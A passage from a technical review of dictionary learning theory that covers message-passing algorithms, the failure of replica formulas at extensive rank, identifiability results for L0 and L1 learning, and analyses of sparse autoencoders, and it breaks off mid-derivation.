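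BiG-AMP drops the r² term from the start. Kabashima and colleagues object that the term is not negligible in general and that removing it can change the solution the algorithm reaches. They also show that the term vanishes when the Nishimori identities hold, so the two algorithms then agree. The 2013 version by Krzakala and colleagues uses the measured r² in place of V, so its variances stay positive automatically.

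### Remedies

The most common remedy is damping, which moves each estimate only part of the way to its new value:

$$\hat F \leftarrow \beta\,\hat F_{\text{new}} + (1-\beta)\,\hat F_{\text{old}}.$$

In the example with a growing shared error, damping changes the multiplier from −7.7 to 1 − 8.7β, so the error shrinks if β is below 0.23. However, damping slows the decay of errors that are not shared. Without it they nearly vanish in two or three passes, but at β = 0.2 they take about 30 passes to fall by a factor of a thousand. Damping does not change the fixed points, but the error no longer follows the state evolution recursion from pass to pass.

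Parker and colleagues adjust β automatically. They monitor a cost that rises when the estimates fit the data poorly or when their distributions move far from the priors. If a step doesn't bring the cost below its largest value over the last few passes, the program reduces β and tries the step again. Otherwise, it raises β. Comparing with several recent passes lets the cost rise briefly. For AMP with a known matrix, they cite a proof that damping can guarantee convergence for any matrix, but they offer no such guarantee when both factors are unknown.

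Subtracting the average sample addresses the second cause directly. The replica formulas already required this step for the running example, and it also makes the average cosine between rows of X zero and removes the growing error. Inactive features then have the value −0.047 instead of 0, and the denoiser has to account for this. Similarly, subtracting from each sample the average of its own coordinates centres every column of F. Neither step helps with groups of correlated features.

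Updating features one at a time and recomputing the residual after each update handles both cases, because each update then corrects only the error left by the earlier ones. When the codes are known, this is the Gauss–Seidel method for least squares, which converges however correlated the features are, provided the codes determine the dictionary uniquely. The number of multiplications stays of the same order, but the updates can no longer run in parallel, so the method is slow on modern hardware.

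When the prior is unknown, Parker and colleagues estimate its parameters from the data by expectation maximisation. They run the loop to convergence, choose the noise variance and prior parameters that best fit the resulting estimates, and repeat. Kabashima and colleagues observe that this amounts to adjusting the parameters until the Nishimori identities hold, and they think it partly explains why BiG-AMP converges well. An analyst can check the identities without knowing the true dictionary, since comparing r² with V needs only the data and the estimates. If the assumed family of distributions is wrong, no setting of its parameters will make the prior correct. Kabashima and colleagues leave the resulting loss of accuracy to future work.

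The number of features N is usually unknown too. Parker and colleagues describe two ways to choose it. The first increases N step by step until a likelihood with a penalty for each extra parameter stops improving. The second starts with a large N and looks for a sudden drop in the singular values, which suits problems with fewer features than dimensions. In superposition, the product FX has rank at most M, so its singular values can't be used to find an N larger than M.

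Restarting from several random points helps when an unlucky start sends two dictionary columns towards the same feature. The free entropy, computed from the estimates alone, shows which run found the better solution. Restarts are unlikely to help in the hard region, because random starts close enough to the true dictionary become exponentially rare as the problem grows. Krzakala and colleagues expect Gibbs sampling, which repeatedly redraws one unknown at a time, to fail in the same region.

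A more thorough remedy is to switch to vector AMP, which treats a whole vector of unknowns as one unit instead of handling each entry separately, so it can account for some correlations that destabilise ordinary AMP. *Bilinear Generalized Vector Approximate Message Passing* (2020) extends vector AMP to two unknown matrices and reports better results than the leading earlier algorithms on problems that include dictionary learning.

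### How the algorithm performs in experiments

In the closest check of the theory, Krzakala and colleagues ran their algorithm on blind calibration problems with 100 to 1,600 features and noise variance Δ = 10⁻⁸, and compared the errors with the predictions for infinite size.

| | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Aspect ratio α | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Density ρ | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Noise in the copy η | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
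| Initial error in the dictionary | about 1% | about 10% |
| Predicted error as samples increase | falls smoothly | jumps |

In both cases the measured errors agreed very well with the prediction at small sample ratios. At larger ratios the algorithm did worse than predicted, by an amount roughly proportional to η/N, so the gap shrank as N grew. The final errors were still small. An L1 method would have done badly on both problems even with the exact dictionary, because the densities are above the L1 limit.

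The paper reports that this algorithm could not yet solve dictionary learning efficiently, because η is then very large and the correction is of order η/N. If the same proportionality held at larger η, going from η = 0.01 to η = 1 with the same finite-size error would take 160,000 features instead of 1,600, and a million times as much computation per pass. These experiments therefore support the theory when the analyst starts with a good copy of the dictionary, but they do not test the threshold of 3.84 samples per feature that the theory predicts for an unknown dictionary at α = 0.5 and ρ = 0.2.

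BiG-AMP did better in practice. Parker and colleagues tested it on synthetic and real data for matrix completion, robust PCA (which separates a low-rank matrix from sparse outliers) and dictionary learning. They report excellent accuracy, often the best of the methods they compared, and competitive running times. So message passing can learn dictionaries with adaptive damping and learned parameters.

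Beating other methods on a benchmark does not test whether an algorithm matches a predicted threshold. That test requires fixing α and ρ, varying the number of samples, and repeating the sweep at increasing problem sizes to see whether the success rate approaches a jump at the predicted threshold. Kabashima and colleagues note that the BiG-AMP papers did not study these phase diagrams. They refer readers to those papers for a robust implementation, and call their own results promising for developing the algorithm further.

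## Why the replica formula is not exact for large dictionaries

The replica derivation assumes that the entries of the noiseless product FX are independent and jointly Gaussian. Maillard, Krzakala and colleagues showed in *Perturbative construction of mean-field equations in extensive-rank matrix factorization and denoising* (2021) that this assumption fails when the number of features grows in proportion to the dimension. Three of the four had worked on the original calculation, and they write that they noticed the flaw in 2017. Christian Schmidt then found in his 2018 doctoral thesis that the formula is wrong even in the simple case of Gaussian factors and noise.

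### The missing correlations

For a given dictionary, the covariance between two coordinates μ and ν of the samples is a sum of N random products, one per feature. If the entries of FX are scaled to variance 1, this covariance is typically about 1/√N in size. Its sign is random, so it averages to zero over all dictionaries, which is why the derivation treats the two coordinates as independent.

In any one data set, however, the covariance is the same in every sample. Call it c, and take two samples l and l′. The product of the coordinates averages c in each sample, so the product of all four entries averages c², and over random dictionaries

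$$\mathbb E\big[Z_{\mu l}\,Z_{\nu l}\,Z_{\mu l'}\,Z_{\nu l'}\big] = \frac1N,\qquad Z = FX.$$

Independent Gaussian entries would give zero. The result depends only on the variances of the entries of F and X, so making the codes sparser does not change it.

In the running example, these correlations are typically 1/16 between two coordinates, and the full training set is large enough to estimate them to within about 0.002. The covariance matrix as a whole is even further from uniform. For random directions with α = 0.25, the data has about nine times as much variance along its strongest direction as along its weakest. A learner can discover all this without identifying any features, but the replica formula's failure solution assumes that such a learner has learned nothing.

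A single value of 1/N is small, but the data contain about M²P² such rectangles, or order N⁴. Each rectangle contributes to the free entropy 1/N times the matching correlation in the residuals, which is also of order 1/N. The total is therefore of order N², as large as the free entropy itself. With a fixed number of factors, the signal in each entry is so weak that the same sum is negligible, and the fixed-rank formula stays exact.

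The replica equations predict that learning can start at π = 1/α even at ρ = 1, when every feature is active in every sample. But no learner can distinguish features with such dense Gaussian codes from rotated mixtures of them. The error is that the equations treat knowledge of the covariance as knowledge of individual features.

### A test with an exact answer

Maillard and colleagues tested the formula on a simpler problem that random matrix theory solves exactly. The signal is a symmetric M × M matrix built from N Gaussian factors, with Gaussian noise of variance Δ:

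$$Y = \frac{1}{\sqrt N}\,XX^\top + \sqrt\Delta\,Z.$$

The task is to estimate the product XXᵀ, which is called denoising. Estimating X itself is factorization.

Since X is Gaussian, rotating the M coordinates doesn't change the distribution of XXᵀ. The eigenvectors of Y are then the best available guess for the eigenvectors of the signal, and only the eigenvalues need correcting. If y is an eigenvalue of Y/√M and f is the density of all such eigenvalues, the optimal correction is

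$$\hat y = y - 2\Delta\;\mathrm{P.V.}\!\int \frac{f(t)}{y-t}\,dt,$$

where P.V. denotes the principal value, which handles the singularity at t = y. Noise pushes neighbouring eigenvalues apart, and the formula moves them back by an amount that depends on where the others lie. Joël Bun and colleagues had already derived this estimator, which statisticians call a rotationally invariant estimator. Maillard and colleagues obtained it again from an integral over all rotations. The error from that integral matched the error measured on matrices with 3,000 rows.

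The replica formula reduces here to multiplying every off-diagonal entry of Y by 1/(1 + Δ), as if the entries of the signal were independent. Its error is Δ/(1 + Δ) in units of the signal's variance. The paper shows the gap only in plots, but evaluating both formulas gives these values:

| Dimensions per factor, α | Noise variance Δ | Exact minimum error | Replica formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
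| 1 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.0036 | 0.0099 |

When there are many more factors than dimensions, the entries of the product are close to independent and the replica formula is nearly right. At α = 0.25, the value in the running example, it overstates the error by at most about 4 per cent. When there are five dimensions per factor, the product has low rank. The exact estimator uses this low rank but the replica formula does not, so the formula overstates the error almost threefold at low noise.

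The small gap at α = 0.25 is only partly reassuring. The test measures error on the product, whereas dictionary learning requires recovering the factors. The symmetric model also has no sample ratio. In dictionary learning, more samples reveal more of the covariance, so the neglected term grows with π even when α is small.

### Attempts at repair

Maillard and colleagues tried to restore the missing terms one order at a time. They multiplied the coupling between the factors and the data by a number η. At η = 0, all the unknowns are independent and the problem is trivial. They expanded the free entropy in powers of η, holding the mean and variance of every unknown fixed, then set η to 1. Physicists call this a high-temperature expansion because weak coupling corresponds to high temperature.

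Stopping at the second order gives exactly the fixed points of the message-passing loop of Kabashima and colleagues. BiG-AMP and its vector version neglect the same terms. For dictionary learning, the next contribution comes at the fourth order, with one term for every rectangle and every feature:

$$\frac{1}{4N^2}\sum_i\sum_{\mu\neq\nu}\sum_{l\neq l'} g_{\mu l}\,g_{\nu l}\,g_{\mu l'}\,g_{\nu l'}\;v^F_{\mu i}\,v^F_{\nu i}\,v^X_{il}\,v^X_{il'}.$$

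Here g is a rescaled residual, and v^F and v^X are the remaining variances of the dictionary and code entries. The term is a product of four such variances, and it goes to zero as the estimates become exact, even though g grows at low noise. The replica formula should therefore be most accurate near full recovery and least accurate near the failure solution.

This also explains why the 2013 blind calibration experiments agreed so well with the theory. The analyst started with a good copy of the dictionary, so the neglected term was already small.

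The expansion has not yet produced a working algorithm. In the symmetric problem, the first correction appears at third order. It improves the estimate when α is small, but can make it worse at α = 5 and low noise. Maillard and colleagues tried simple iterations of the third-order factorization equations, which either diverged or converged to zero. They conjecture that the full series is exact, but did not find its general term.

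*Statistical limits of dictionary learning* (Barbier and Macris, 2021) introduces a spectral replica method, which describes the state of the learner by a whole distribution of eigenvalues instead of a single overlap for each matrix. The method gives a closed formula for the free entropy under Gaussian noise that Maillard and colleagues describe as conjecturally exact. Evaluating the formula requires solving equations like those of a fluid flowing between prescribed start and end states, and nobody had done so for the cases of interest. A later paper by Barbier calls the solution unsatisfactory for this reason.

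In *The Decimation Scheme for Symmetric Matrix Factorization*, Camilli and Mézard (2023) chose a suboptimal method, decimation, because they could analyse it. Decimation looks for one factor at a time by searching for a vector that fits the data well, subtracting that vector's contribution, and repeating the search on what is left. Each step resembles recalling one pattern from an associative memory, a neural network that stores patterns in its connections, and the number of factors the method can handle corresponds to the memory's capacity. For factors whose entries are 0, +1 or −1, Camilli and Mézard find that this capacity grows without limit as the factors become sparser. They also give an algorithm that needs no prior hint about the factors.

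Decimation searches for one factor at a time, so it drops the requirement that different estimates stay nearly perpendicular, which would keep two of them from converging on the same factor. It therefore works only at fairly low noise. Its running time also grows exponentially with the dimension, so it shows what information the data contain but is not a practical way to extract it.

### When the eigenvectors are enough

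A denoiser that corrects only eigenvalues is optimal when the signal has no preferred directions. For the symmetric problem with independent entries, only Gaussian factors satisfy this exactly. Dictionary learning with a Gaussian dictionary satisfies half of this condition. Rotating the M coordinates of every sample leaves the distribution of FX unchanged, but mixing the P samples with one another changes it, because it removes the zeros from the codes.

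The rectangular version of the denoiser works on singular values. *Extensive-Rank Matrix Denoising Under i.i.d. Non-Gaussian Noise* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts from a rule by Troiani and colleagues that is optimal for Gaussian noise and rotationally invariant signals, and improves on it when the noise is sparse, meaning that a few entries of the matrix are badly corrupted and the rest are exact. The algorithm alternates between correcting singular values and cleaning individual entries. On 2,000 × 2,000 matrices of rank 600 with 15 per cent of entries corrupted, the measured errors closely matched the predictions of a state evolution, which rests on an unproved conjecture. The algorithm also recovered the matrix over a wider range of ranks and corruption levels than BiG-AMP.

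Their limit on recovery is another counting bound. An m × m matrix of rank r has r(2m − r) free parameters, and the corrupted entries add ρm² more, where ρ here is the fraction of corrupted entries. Their algorithm cannot recover the matrix exactly when the total exceeds the m² observed entries. In the experiment above, the total is 66 per cent of m².

This method helps little when the dictionary is in superposition. With more features than dimensions and plenty of samples, FX has full rank, so there is no low-rank structure to use for removing the noise. Removing noise this way also doesn't find the dictionary, because singular vectors, like principal components, mix many features.

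### Denoising and factorization as separate phases

Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2024), in *On the phase diagram of extensive-rank symmetric matrix denoising beyond rotational invariance*, studied the symmetric problem with non-Gaussian factors. Guilhem Semerjian had conjectured that the rotationally invariant estimator always remains optimal and that only the mean and variance of the factors' entries matter.

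This conjecture is false when the entries take a finite number of values. If each entry of X is +1 or −1, for example, Y can provide at most ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats of information about it. With Gaussian entries, the information per entry grows without limit as the noise falls, so the two cases must differ once the Gaussian value exceeds ln 2, if not before.

To study what happens before that point, Barbier and colleagues sampled the posterior with Monte Carlo simulations of small matrices. The simulations suggest a denoising phase at high noise and a factorization phase at lower noise. In the denoising phase, the information and the error match the Gaussian case, and no estimator beats the rotationally invariant one. In the factorization phase, the error of the best estimator drops below that of the rotationally invariant one. The drop sharpens as the matrices grow, which suggests a jump in the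 infinite limit. Barbier and colleagues also argue that the factors themselves can be found only in the factorization phase.

With 28 random-sign factors in 40 dimensions, the better state appears when the noise variance falls below about 0.19 of the signal variance. The replica equations, linearised around zero overlap, instead predict that the overlap starts to grow once the noise falls below about 0.43. Between 0.19 and 0.43 they therefore predict that the factors can be partly estimated, while the simulations suggest that only the product can be estimated.

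The equations are more accurate in the factorization phase. Barbier and colleagues rederived them with a different method, removing one row of X at a time and modeling the influence of the remaining rows as a simple effective noise. They conjecture that the equations are exact in this phase. In simulations with 20 to 60 dimensions and half as many factors, the error fell exponentially as the signal grew stronger, and the largest simulations closely matched the theory.

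Results from small matrices could be misleading, but some of the effects of size are understood. With 10 factors in 20 dimensions, the information levelled off at 0.583 nats per entry instead of 0.693. The order and signs of the factors, which the data cannot determine, account for the difference of 0.110. This difference per entry vanishes as the matrices grow.

Algorithms performed much worse. With 28 factors in 40 dimensions, a Monte Carlo run from a random start had a higher error than the rotationally invariant estimator in the factorization phase. Averaging 32 such runs only matched the estimator. Only runs that started at the true factors achieved a lower error. Barbier and colleagues conclude that factorization is hard throughout this phase, even at very low noise. In the spiked matrix model, by contrast, a strong enough signal always makes the problem easy.

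These results don't transfer directly to sparse dictionary learning, because the matrices are symmetric and the factors in the simulations take two nonzero values. Barbier and colleagues leave open whether factors with continuous values also have a factorization phase, since the information argument only works for a finite number of values.

Exact zeros allow a different argument. In superposition, if both F and X are dense and Gaussian, the product FX can vary in all MP directions, so at low noise the information in the data grows as ½MP ln(1/Δ). Sparse codes have only about MN + ρNP continuous unknowns, and the information cannot grow faster than half that number times ln(1/Δ). If

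$$MP > MN + \rho NP,$$

the sparse case must differ from the Gaussian one once the noise is low enough. This is the counting bound again. Above it, a sufficiently careful learner can in principle exploit the sparsity of the codes, although the argument doesn't show that the learner can then identify every feature.

### What is left of the phase diagram

The earlier phase diagram made three separate claims, and they do not all depend on the flawed assumption.

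**Recovery always requires at least as many samples as the counting bound.** If the unknowns outnumber the equations by a margin proportional to N², a continuous family of dictionaries and codes with the same zeros fits the noiseless data exactly. This argument requires strengths that vary continuously, as they do in the running example. It does not use the replica method, so the minimum of 293 samples still holds.

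The replica formula predicts that, for noiseless data, any number of samples above the bound is enough to recover the dictionary. This is still a conjecture. The neglected terms vanish near exact recovery, which supports it, and Barbier and colleagues conjecture that the equations hold in the factorization phase, which would also support it. Theorems support it only at much larger sample sizes. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) is one of the papers that study this question.

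One argument for uniqueness starts with noiseless samples, each with k active features out of N, where N > 2k and any 2k feature directions are linearly independent. Let C be the number of ways to choose k of the N features. For a given group of k features, suppose we have more than (k − 1)C samples in which exactly that group is active.

A rival dictionary of the same size must represent each of these samples with k of its columns. There are only C such groups of columns, so at least k of the samples must use the same one. With random strengths, those k samples span the true group's subspace, so the rival group spans it too. This holds for every true group. The subspaces of all the groups that contain feature i share only the line through feature i, and the rival dictionary can reproduce the full pattern of subspaces only if its columns lie on the same lines.

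For 8 active features out of 256, the argument needs about 10³⁰ samples in total, far more than even the theorem of Aharon and colleagues requires. Such results prove that sparse data can determine a dictionary, but they don't settle whether 293 samples, or even 300, are enough. The condition on 2k directions also limits the argument to samples with at most M/2 active features, whereas the replica prediction extends to nearly M.

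The claim that message passing succeeds above the algorithmic threshold is the weakest of the three. State evolution for the joint loop uses the same assumption as the replica calculation, so it doesn't describe the loop exactly even at infinite size. The limit π = 1/α comes from the behaviour near the failure solution, where the neglected terms are largest.

The middle solution, in which recovery is partial, may be an artefact for the same reason. In the symmetric model, the equations have a corresponding solution at noise levels where simulations recover no information about the factors. The threshold of 3.84 samples per feature at α = 0.5 and ρ = 0.2 depends on where the middle solution vanishes, so it may also be wrong.

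The hard phase in the symmetric model has no end, which also raises the possibility that no fixed number of samples per feature is enough for a fast dictionary learning algorithm. Dictionary learning may behave differently, since collecting more samples is not the same as reducing the noise. But if the number of samples that fast algorithms need grows as N² instead of N, most of the running example's apparent margin disappears, because its training set is about 250 times the predicted threshold but only four times N².

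## Learning the dictionary with a sparsity penalty

The thresholds so far apply to a learner that is given the distributions of the dictionary and the codes and weights every explanation of the data by its probability. A sparse autoencoder is instead trained, without those distributions, to find a single dictionary that keeps the reconstruction error low while few units are active. Even with unlimited data and a perfect optimiser, this can give the wrong dictionary, because the true one may not minimise the objective.

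### Limiting the number of nonzeros

The most direct way to ask for sparsity is to cap the number of nonzero code entries, known as the L0 norm:

$$\min_{F,X}\;\|Y-FX\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|X\|_0\le\theta NP.$$

Here θ is the density the learner allows, and a further constraint fixes the overall size of F. Sakata and Kabashima (2012), in *Statistical Mechanics of Dictionary Learning*, applied the replica method to this objective, with noiseless data and Gaussian strengths. The true dictionary has zero error on such data, so the learner can fail only if wrong dictionaries also reach zero error.

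When θ equals the true density, the true dictionary becomes locally stable at the counting bound, π = α/(α − ρ). Wrong dictionaries with no overlap with the truth stop fitting perfectly only later, at

$$\pi_F=\frac{\alpha}{(\sqrt\alpha-\sqrt{\theta_{\text{eff}}})^2},\qquad \theta_{\text{eff}}=\theta+2v\,\varphi(v),$$

where φ is the standard Gaussian density and v is the level that a standard Gaussian exceeds in absolute value with probability θ. The term 2vφ(v) comes from entries close to the cutoff between zero and nonzero. The learner can switch these on or off to improve the fit, which gives it extra freedom. The formula requires α to exceed θ_eff, which is larger than the density. At α = 0.5 the condition fails above a density of about 0.124, whereas message passing with the true distributions works up to 0.317.

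| Samples per feature needed, no noise | α = 0.5, ρ = 0.1 | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible learner | 1.25 | 1.14 |
| Message passing with the true distributions | 2.04 | 4.02 |
| L0 learner, 2012 formula | about 255 | about 90 |

The value in the last row is probably far too high. Sakata and Kabashima report that their replica-symmetric solution is unstable, and they speculate that the formula gives only an upper bound. The counting argument also suggests a lower value. Above the counting bound, a wrong dictionary has fewer free numbers than equations for each choice of nonzero entries, so it could fit noiseless data perfectly only by coincidence. In their 2013 paper, Sakata and Kabashima plot the L0 condition next to the Bayesian one and attribute the large gap to the value of knowing the correct distributions. Part of that gap may instead come from the replica-symmetric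 approximation.

They also tested local stability numerically by counting the directions in which F and X can change without changing their product. At α = 0.5 and ρ = 0.1, the number of such directions grows as N² below π = 1.25 but only as N above it. They conclude that exact recovery is difficult when P is proportional to N, although the error per entry becomes negligible. At least some of the remaining directions are harmless, because the constraint fixes the size of the whole dictionary and not of each column. Any column can therefore grow while its row of codes shrinks, which accounts for about N directions.

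Allowing too many nonzeros raises the sample ratio at which the true dictionary becomes stable. If the true density is 0.1 and the learner allows 0.12, that ratio rises from 1.25 to about 1.9.

In practice, nobody can minimise the L0 objective at scale, because finding the code with the fewest nonzeros is NP-hard even for a single sample with a known dictionary. Most methods therefore use the L1 norm.

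### The L1 objective near the true dictionary

Gribonval and Schnass (2009), in *Dictionary Identification*, studied the problem

$$\min_{F,X}\;\sum_{i,l}|X_{il}|\quad\text{subject to}\quad FX=Y,\;\text{columns of } F \text{ of length } 1.$$

This is the problem an L1-penalised learner solves when the penalty is very small. If L1 decoding fails with the true dictionary, the true pair cannot be a minimum, so the earlier decoding limits also apply. For the running example's dimensions, the limit is about 23 active features.

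The objective is not convex, so Gribonval and Schnass asked when the true dictionary is at least a local minimum. Tilting one column shows where their condition comes from. Add to column ℓ a small multiple ε of column k, and rescale it to length 1. Let μ be the cosine between the two columns. To keep the product FX the same, the codes must change, which affects the L1 norm in three ways:

- The strengths of feature ℓ grow by a factor of 1 + εμ, because the rescaling shortened its column.
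- In samples where feature k is active, its strength changes by −ε times the strength of ℓ. This lowers the cost if both strengths have the same sign and ε is positive.
- In samples where k is inactive, its zero becomes a nonzero number, which always raises the cost.

No small tilt in either direction lowers the cost if

$$\Big|\sum_{l:\,k\text{ active}}\mathrm{sign}(X_{kl})X_{\ell l}-\mu\sum_l|X_{\ell l}|\Big|\;\le\;\sum_{l:\,k\text{ inactive}}|X_{\ell l}|.$$

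The full condition lets all the other columns tilt towards column k at once, column ℓ by an amount z_ℓ. If u_{kℓ} is the expression inside the bars above, then for every k and every choice of z,

$$\Big|\sum_{\ell\ne k}z_\ell u_{k\ell}\Big|\;\le\;\sum_{l:\,k\text{ inactive}}\Big|\sum_{\ell\ne k}z_\ell X_{\ell l}\Big|.$$

Gribonval and Schnass proved that this condition is necessary for any dictionary that spans the space, provided the true codes have the smallest L1 norm for that dictionary. When N = M, the condition is also sufficient if the inequality is strict. They left open whether a similar condition is sufficient in superposition.

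In the running example, setting each z_ℓ to the cosine between columns ℓ and k makes the left side about 0.19 per sample and the right side about 0.42, so the true dictionary passes this test.

The pair condition becomes simple when strengths are never negative. Let c be the share of feature ℓ's total strength that occurs in samples where feature k is also active. The inequality reduces to

$$c\le\frac{1+\mu}{2}.$$

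For independent features, c is the density, 1/32 in the running example. For perpendicular features, the true dictionary stops being a local minimum once more than half of one feature's strength occurs in samples where another feature is active. If each strength is independently as likely to be negative as positive, the sum over samples where k is active nearly cancels, so firing together does much less harm. Most of the theorems assume such symmetric strengths, so they don't cover this problem, which affects the non-negative codes of sparse autoencoders.

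### One feature that fires only with another

Suppose feature 1 sometimes fires alone, and feature 2 fires only when feature 1 does. For example, feature 1 could be "French text" and feature 2 "French verb". Let their directions f₁ and f₂ be perpendicular and all strengths equal to 1. Now replace the second column with the merged direction (f₁ + f₂)/√2. Both dictionaries reconstruct every sample exactly, but at different L1 cost:

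| Sample | True columns | f₁ and the merged column |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 alone | 1 | 1 |
| Both features | 1 + 1 = 2 | √2 ≈ 1.41 |

The merged dictionary is the global minimum. When every column has length 1, the L1 penalty on a sample can't be lower than the sample's length, and the merged dictionary reaches that minimum on both kinds of sample. Limiting the number of nonzeros also favors the merged dictionary here, because it needs only one active unit for either kind of sample. The unit for feature 1 is inactive in samples that contain both features.

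Merging is only partial when the strengths vary. As in the running example, let the strengths a of feature 1 and b of feature 2 be independent and uniform between 1 and 2. Tilting the second column towards f₁ keeps lowering the penalty until the column points along the sample with the highest ratio of feature 2 to feature 1, where a = 1 and b = 2. Any further tilt would require a negative code for that sample. The best second column is therefore (f₁ + 2f₂)/√5, which lowers the average penalty on samples with both features from 3 to 2.43. Its cosine with f₂ is 0.89, below the 0.95 required for a matched feature. The unit for feature 1 then has activation a − b/2 instead of a, so it underestimates feature 1 whenever feature 2 is present.

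In this version, the L0 objective has the same value for both dictionaries, because each uses two active units when both features are present. The L1 penalty is lower for the wrong dictionary, so an L1 learner prefers it however much data it has. A method that used the independence of the strengths would favour the true dictionary, because the tilted column makes the two codes correlated.

Extra columns create a weaker version of this problem even when features are independent. If an autoencoder has more units than there are features, pointing a spare column along f₁ + f₂ lowers the loss on every sample that contains both. In the running example, any given pair occurs together in about one sample in a thousand, so each such column lowers the average loss only slightly.

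### Shrinkage

A positive penalty also biases the codes. For a sample containing a single feature of strength x, the learner minimises (x − z)² + λz, which gives z = x − λ/2. This reduction is called shrinkage. If λ = 0.2, every isolated feature reads 0.1 too low, and features weaker than 0.1 disappear. When two features with cosine μ are active together, each reads too low by

$$\frac{\lambda}{2(1+\mu)},$$

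so features that partly cancel each other shrink more. At μ = −0.5 the reduction is twice that of an isolated feature.

Shrinkage can also distort the directions. It leaves a small part of every active feature in each sample's residual, and the update to a decoder column averages the residual over the samples where its unit is active. The column therefore moves slightly towards the features that are usually active with its own. If all features are independent, each contributes only weakly, but a feature that is always active with the column's own contributes in every sample, giving the same tilt as in the calculation above.

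Shrinkage is easier to remove than merging. Top-k autoencoders avoid it, and gated autoencoders address it by detecting features and estimating their strengths in separate computations. Neither design removes the incentive to merge, because a merged column still represents two features with one active unit.

### How many active features the theorems allow

The theorems on L1 learning differ most in how many features they allow to be active at once. For a square dictionary with independent Gaussian strengths, Gribonval and Schnass prove that the truth is a local minimum, with high probability, if for every feature the root of the summed squared cosines with all the others is below

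$$1-\rho-\frac{1.25}{\sqrt\pi},$$

where π is the sample ratio. The number of samples then has to grow only as N log N. The density can be high if the columns are nearly perpendicular. No such condition can hold in strong superposition, because the squared cosines of a feature with the others add up to at least N/M − 1 on average. Once N reaches 2M, this sum is 1 or more.

In two dimensions, Gribonval and Schnass also examined the whole objective. With 1,000 samples, a density of 0.7 and nearly perpendicular features, its only minima were the true dictionary and the same dictionary with its features reordered.

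Geng, Wang and Wright (2011), in *On the Local Correctness of ℓ1-minimization for Dictionary Learning*, gave the first proof for dictionaries with more features than dimensions. It assumes that exactly k features are active in each sample and requires k to be at most a constant divided by μ, where μ is now the largest cosine between any two columns. The number of samples must grow faster than N³k. *Local stability and robustness of sparse dictionary learning* (2012) covers noisy data and similarly requires the cosines to be at most of order 1/k. Gribonval, Jenatton and Bach (2014), in *Sparse and spurious*, extended the analysis to dictionaries in superposition and to data with some outliers.

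For random directions, the largest cosine μ is roughly 2√(ln N / M). A limit of 1/μ therefore allows about √M active features, up to a logarithmic factor, whereas the number of active features in the physicists' model is proportional to M. The proofs therefore cover only densities that shrink to zero as the problem grows. In the running example, the largest of the 32,640 pairwise cosines is typically about 0.5. The classical guarantee for L1 decoding with a known dictionary, which the proof by Geng and colleagues resembles, requires k < (1 + 1/μ)/2. That allows only one active feature, while the threshold from state evolution allows 23. The proofs also require on the order of N³k samples, which is about 134 million, or 512 times the training set, before any constant factor.

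L1 learning does better in practice than the proofs guarantee. Geng and colleagues ran a local L1 algorithm on synthetic data with only 5N ln N samples, at aspect ratios of 1, 0.8 and 0.6. Recovery went fairly sharply from success in every trial to failure in every trial as the codes became denser, the kind of transition the physicists predict.

*Local Identifiability of l1-minimization Dictionary Learning* (Wu and Yu, 2015) also narrows the gap with a more refined analysis. For square dictionaries, it allows an average of order 1/μ² active features. For random directions this is about M divided by a logarithm, which is close to the proportional limit. However, these dictionaries are not in superposition, and the result, like the others, is about local minima. A learner that starts far from the true dictionary could still end up at a different solution.

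### Autoencoders trained on reconstruction alone

Two recent analyses study the autoencoder itself, without the L1 penalty. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) assume a network without biases whose decoder is the transpose of its encoder. It computes codes x̂ = ReLU(Wy) and a reconstruction ŷ = Wᵀx̂. They claim that if overlapping features form opposite pairs or regular polygons, the transposed true dictionary, W = Fᵀ, is an optimal encoder. The decoder then has the correct directions, but the codes can be badly wrong.

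In Cui and colleagues' first example, features 2 and 3 point in opposite directions and have strengths 1.0 and 0.8. The network outputs 0.2 and 0. In the second, three features at 120 degrees to each other have strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and the network outputs 0.3, 0 and 0. They call these effects feature shrinking and feature vanishing. Unlike the shrinkage above, these effects don't come from a penalty.

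Much of the loss would occur with any decoder, because different feature strengths can produce the same sample. Opposite features with strengths 1.0 and 0.8 produce the same sample as strengths 0.2 and 0. In the second example, the sample is also consistent with strengths 0.4, 0.2 and 0. An iterative decoder that searches for a sparse non-negative code would find those values, so only the difference between them and the network's 0.3, 0 and 0 is due to the single-pass encoder.

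The claim of optimality is false for the three features at 120 degrees. The proof shows only that the average residual is zero, which does not establish a minimum. Suppose every active strength is 1. The network reconstructs one-feature samples exactly but returns two-feature samples at half their proper length. Scaling up the weights to increase every output by a small fraction δ adds δ² to the squared error on a one-feature sample and removes about δ/2 from the error on a two-feature sample. If two features sometimes fire together, a small enough δ therefore lowers the total error, so the true directions at their original scale are not optimal.

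Cui and colleagues then consider extreme sparsity, where the probability that a feature is active tends to zero. Almost every nonempty sample then contains only one feature. If no two columns of F have a positive cosine, W = Fᵀ reconstructs these samples exactly and recovers their codes. Both assumptions are very restrictive. In the running example, only 0.3 per cent of samples contain at most one active feature. At most 2M nonzero vectors in M dimensions can avoid positive cosines with each other, and the example has 4M features.

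They also claim that this solution is unique when the network has as many units as there are features, but the proof covers only the case of two perpendicular features. One counterexample has four features in the plane, pointing north, east, south and west. A network whose four units point north-east, south-east, south-west and north-west also reconstructs every sample exactly, whatever the codes are, because each pair of opposite units copies one coordinate. More generally, any ReLU autoencoder with at least 2M units can copy its input without learning the features. In the four-feature case, an L1 penalty rules out this solution, since the activations for a sample containing only the north feature sum to 1 with the true columns and √2 with the diagonal ones. Limiting the network to one active unit also rules it out.

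Extreme sparsity therefore does not guarantee recovery without some pressure towards sparse codes, and failure at lower sparsity has been shown only for a particular solution of a simplified network. The synthetic experiments support the weaker claim that units mix fewer features when the true codes are sparser. Cui and colleagues trained autoencoders with 200 units on 20-dimensional inputs and found that the average number of true features activating the same unit fell steadily as sparsity increased.

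Their remedy changes how much each input coordinate counts. Let e = x − x̂ be the error in the codes. The training loss is ‖Fe‖², whereas an analyst who wants the true codes would prefer to minimise ‖e‖². With a weight γ on each coordinate, collected in a diagonal matrix Γ, the difference between the two losses at W = Fᵀ becomes

$$e^\top\big(F^\top\Gamma^2F-I\big)e.$$

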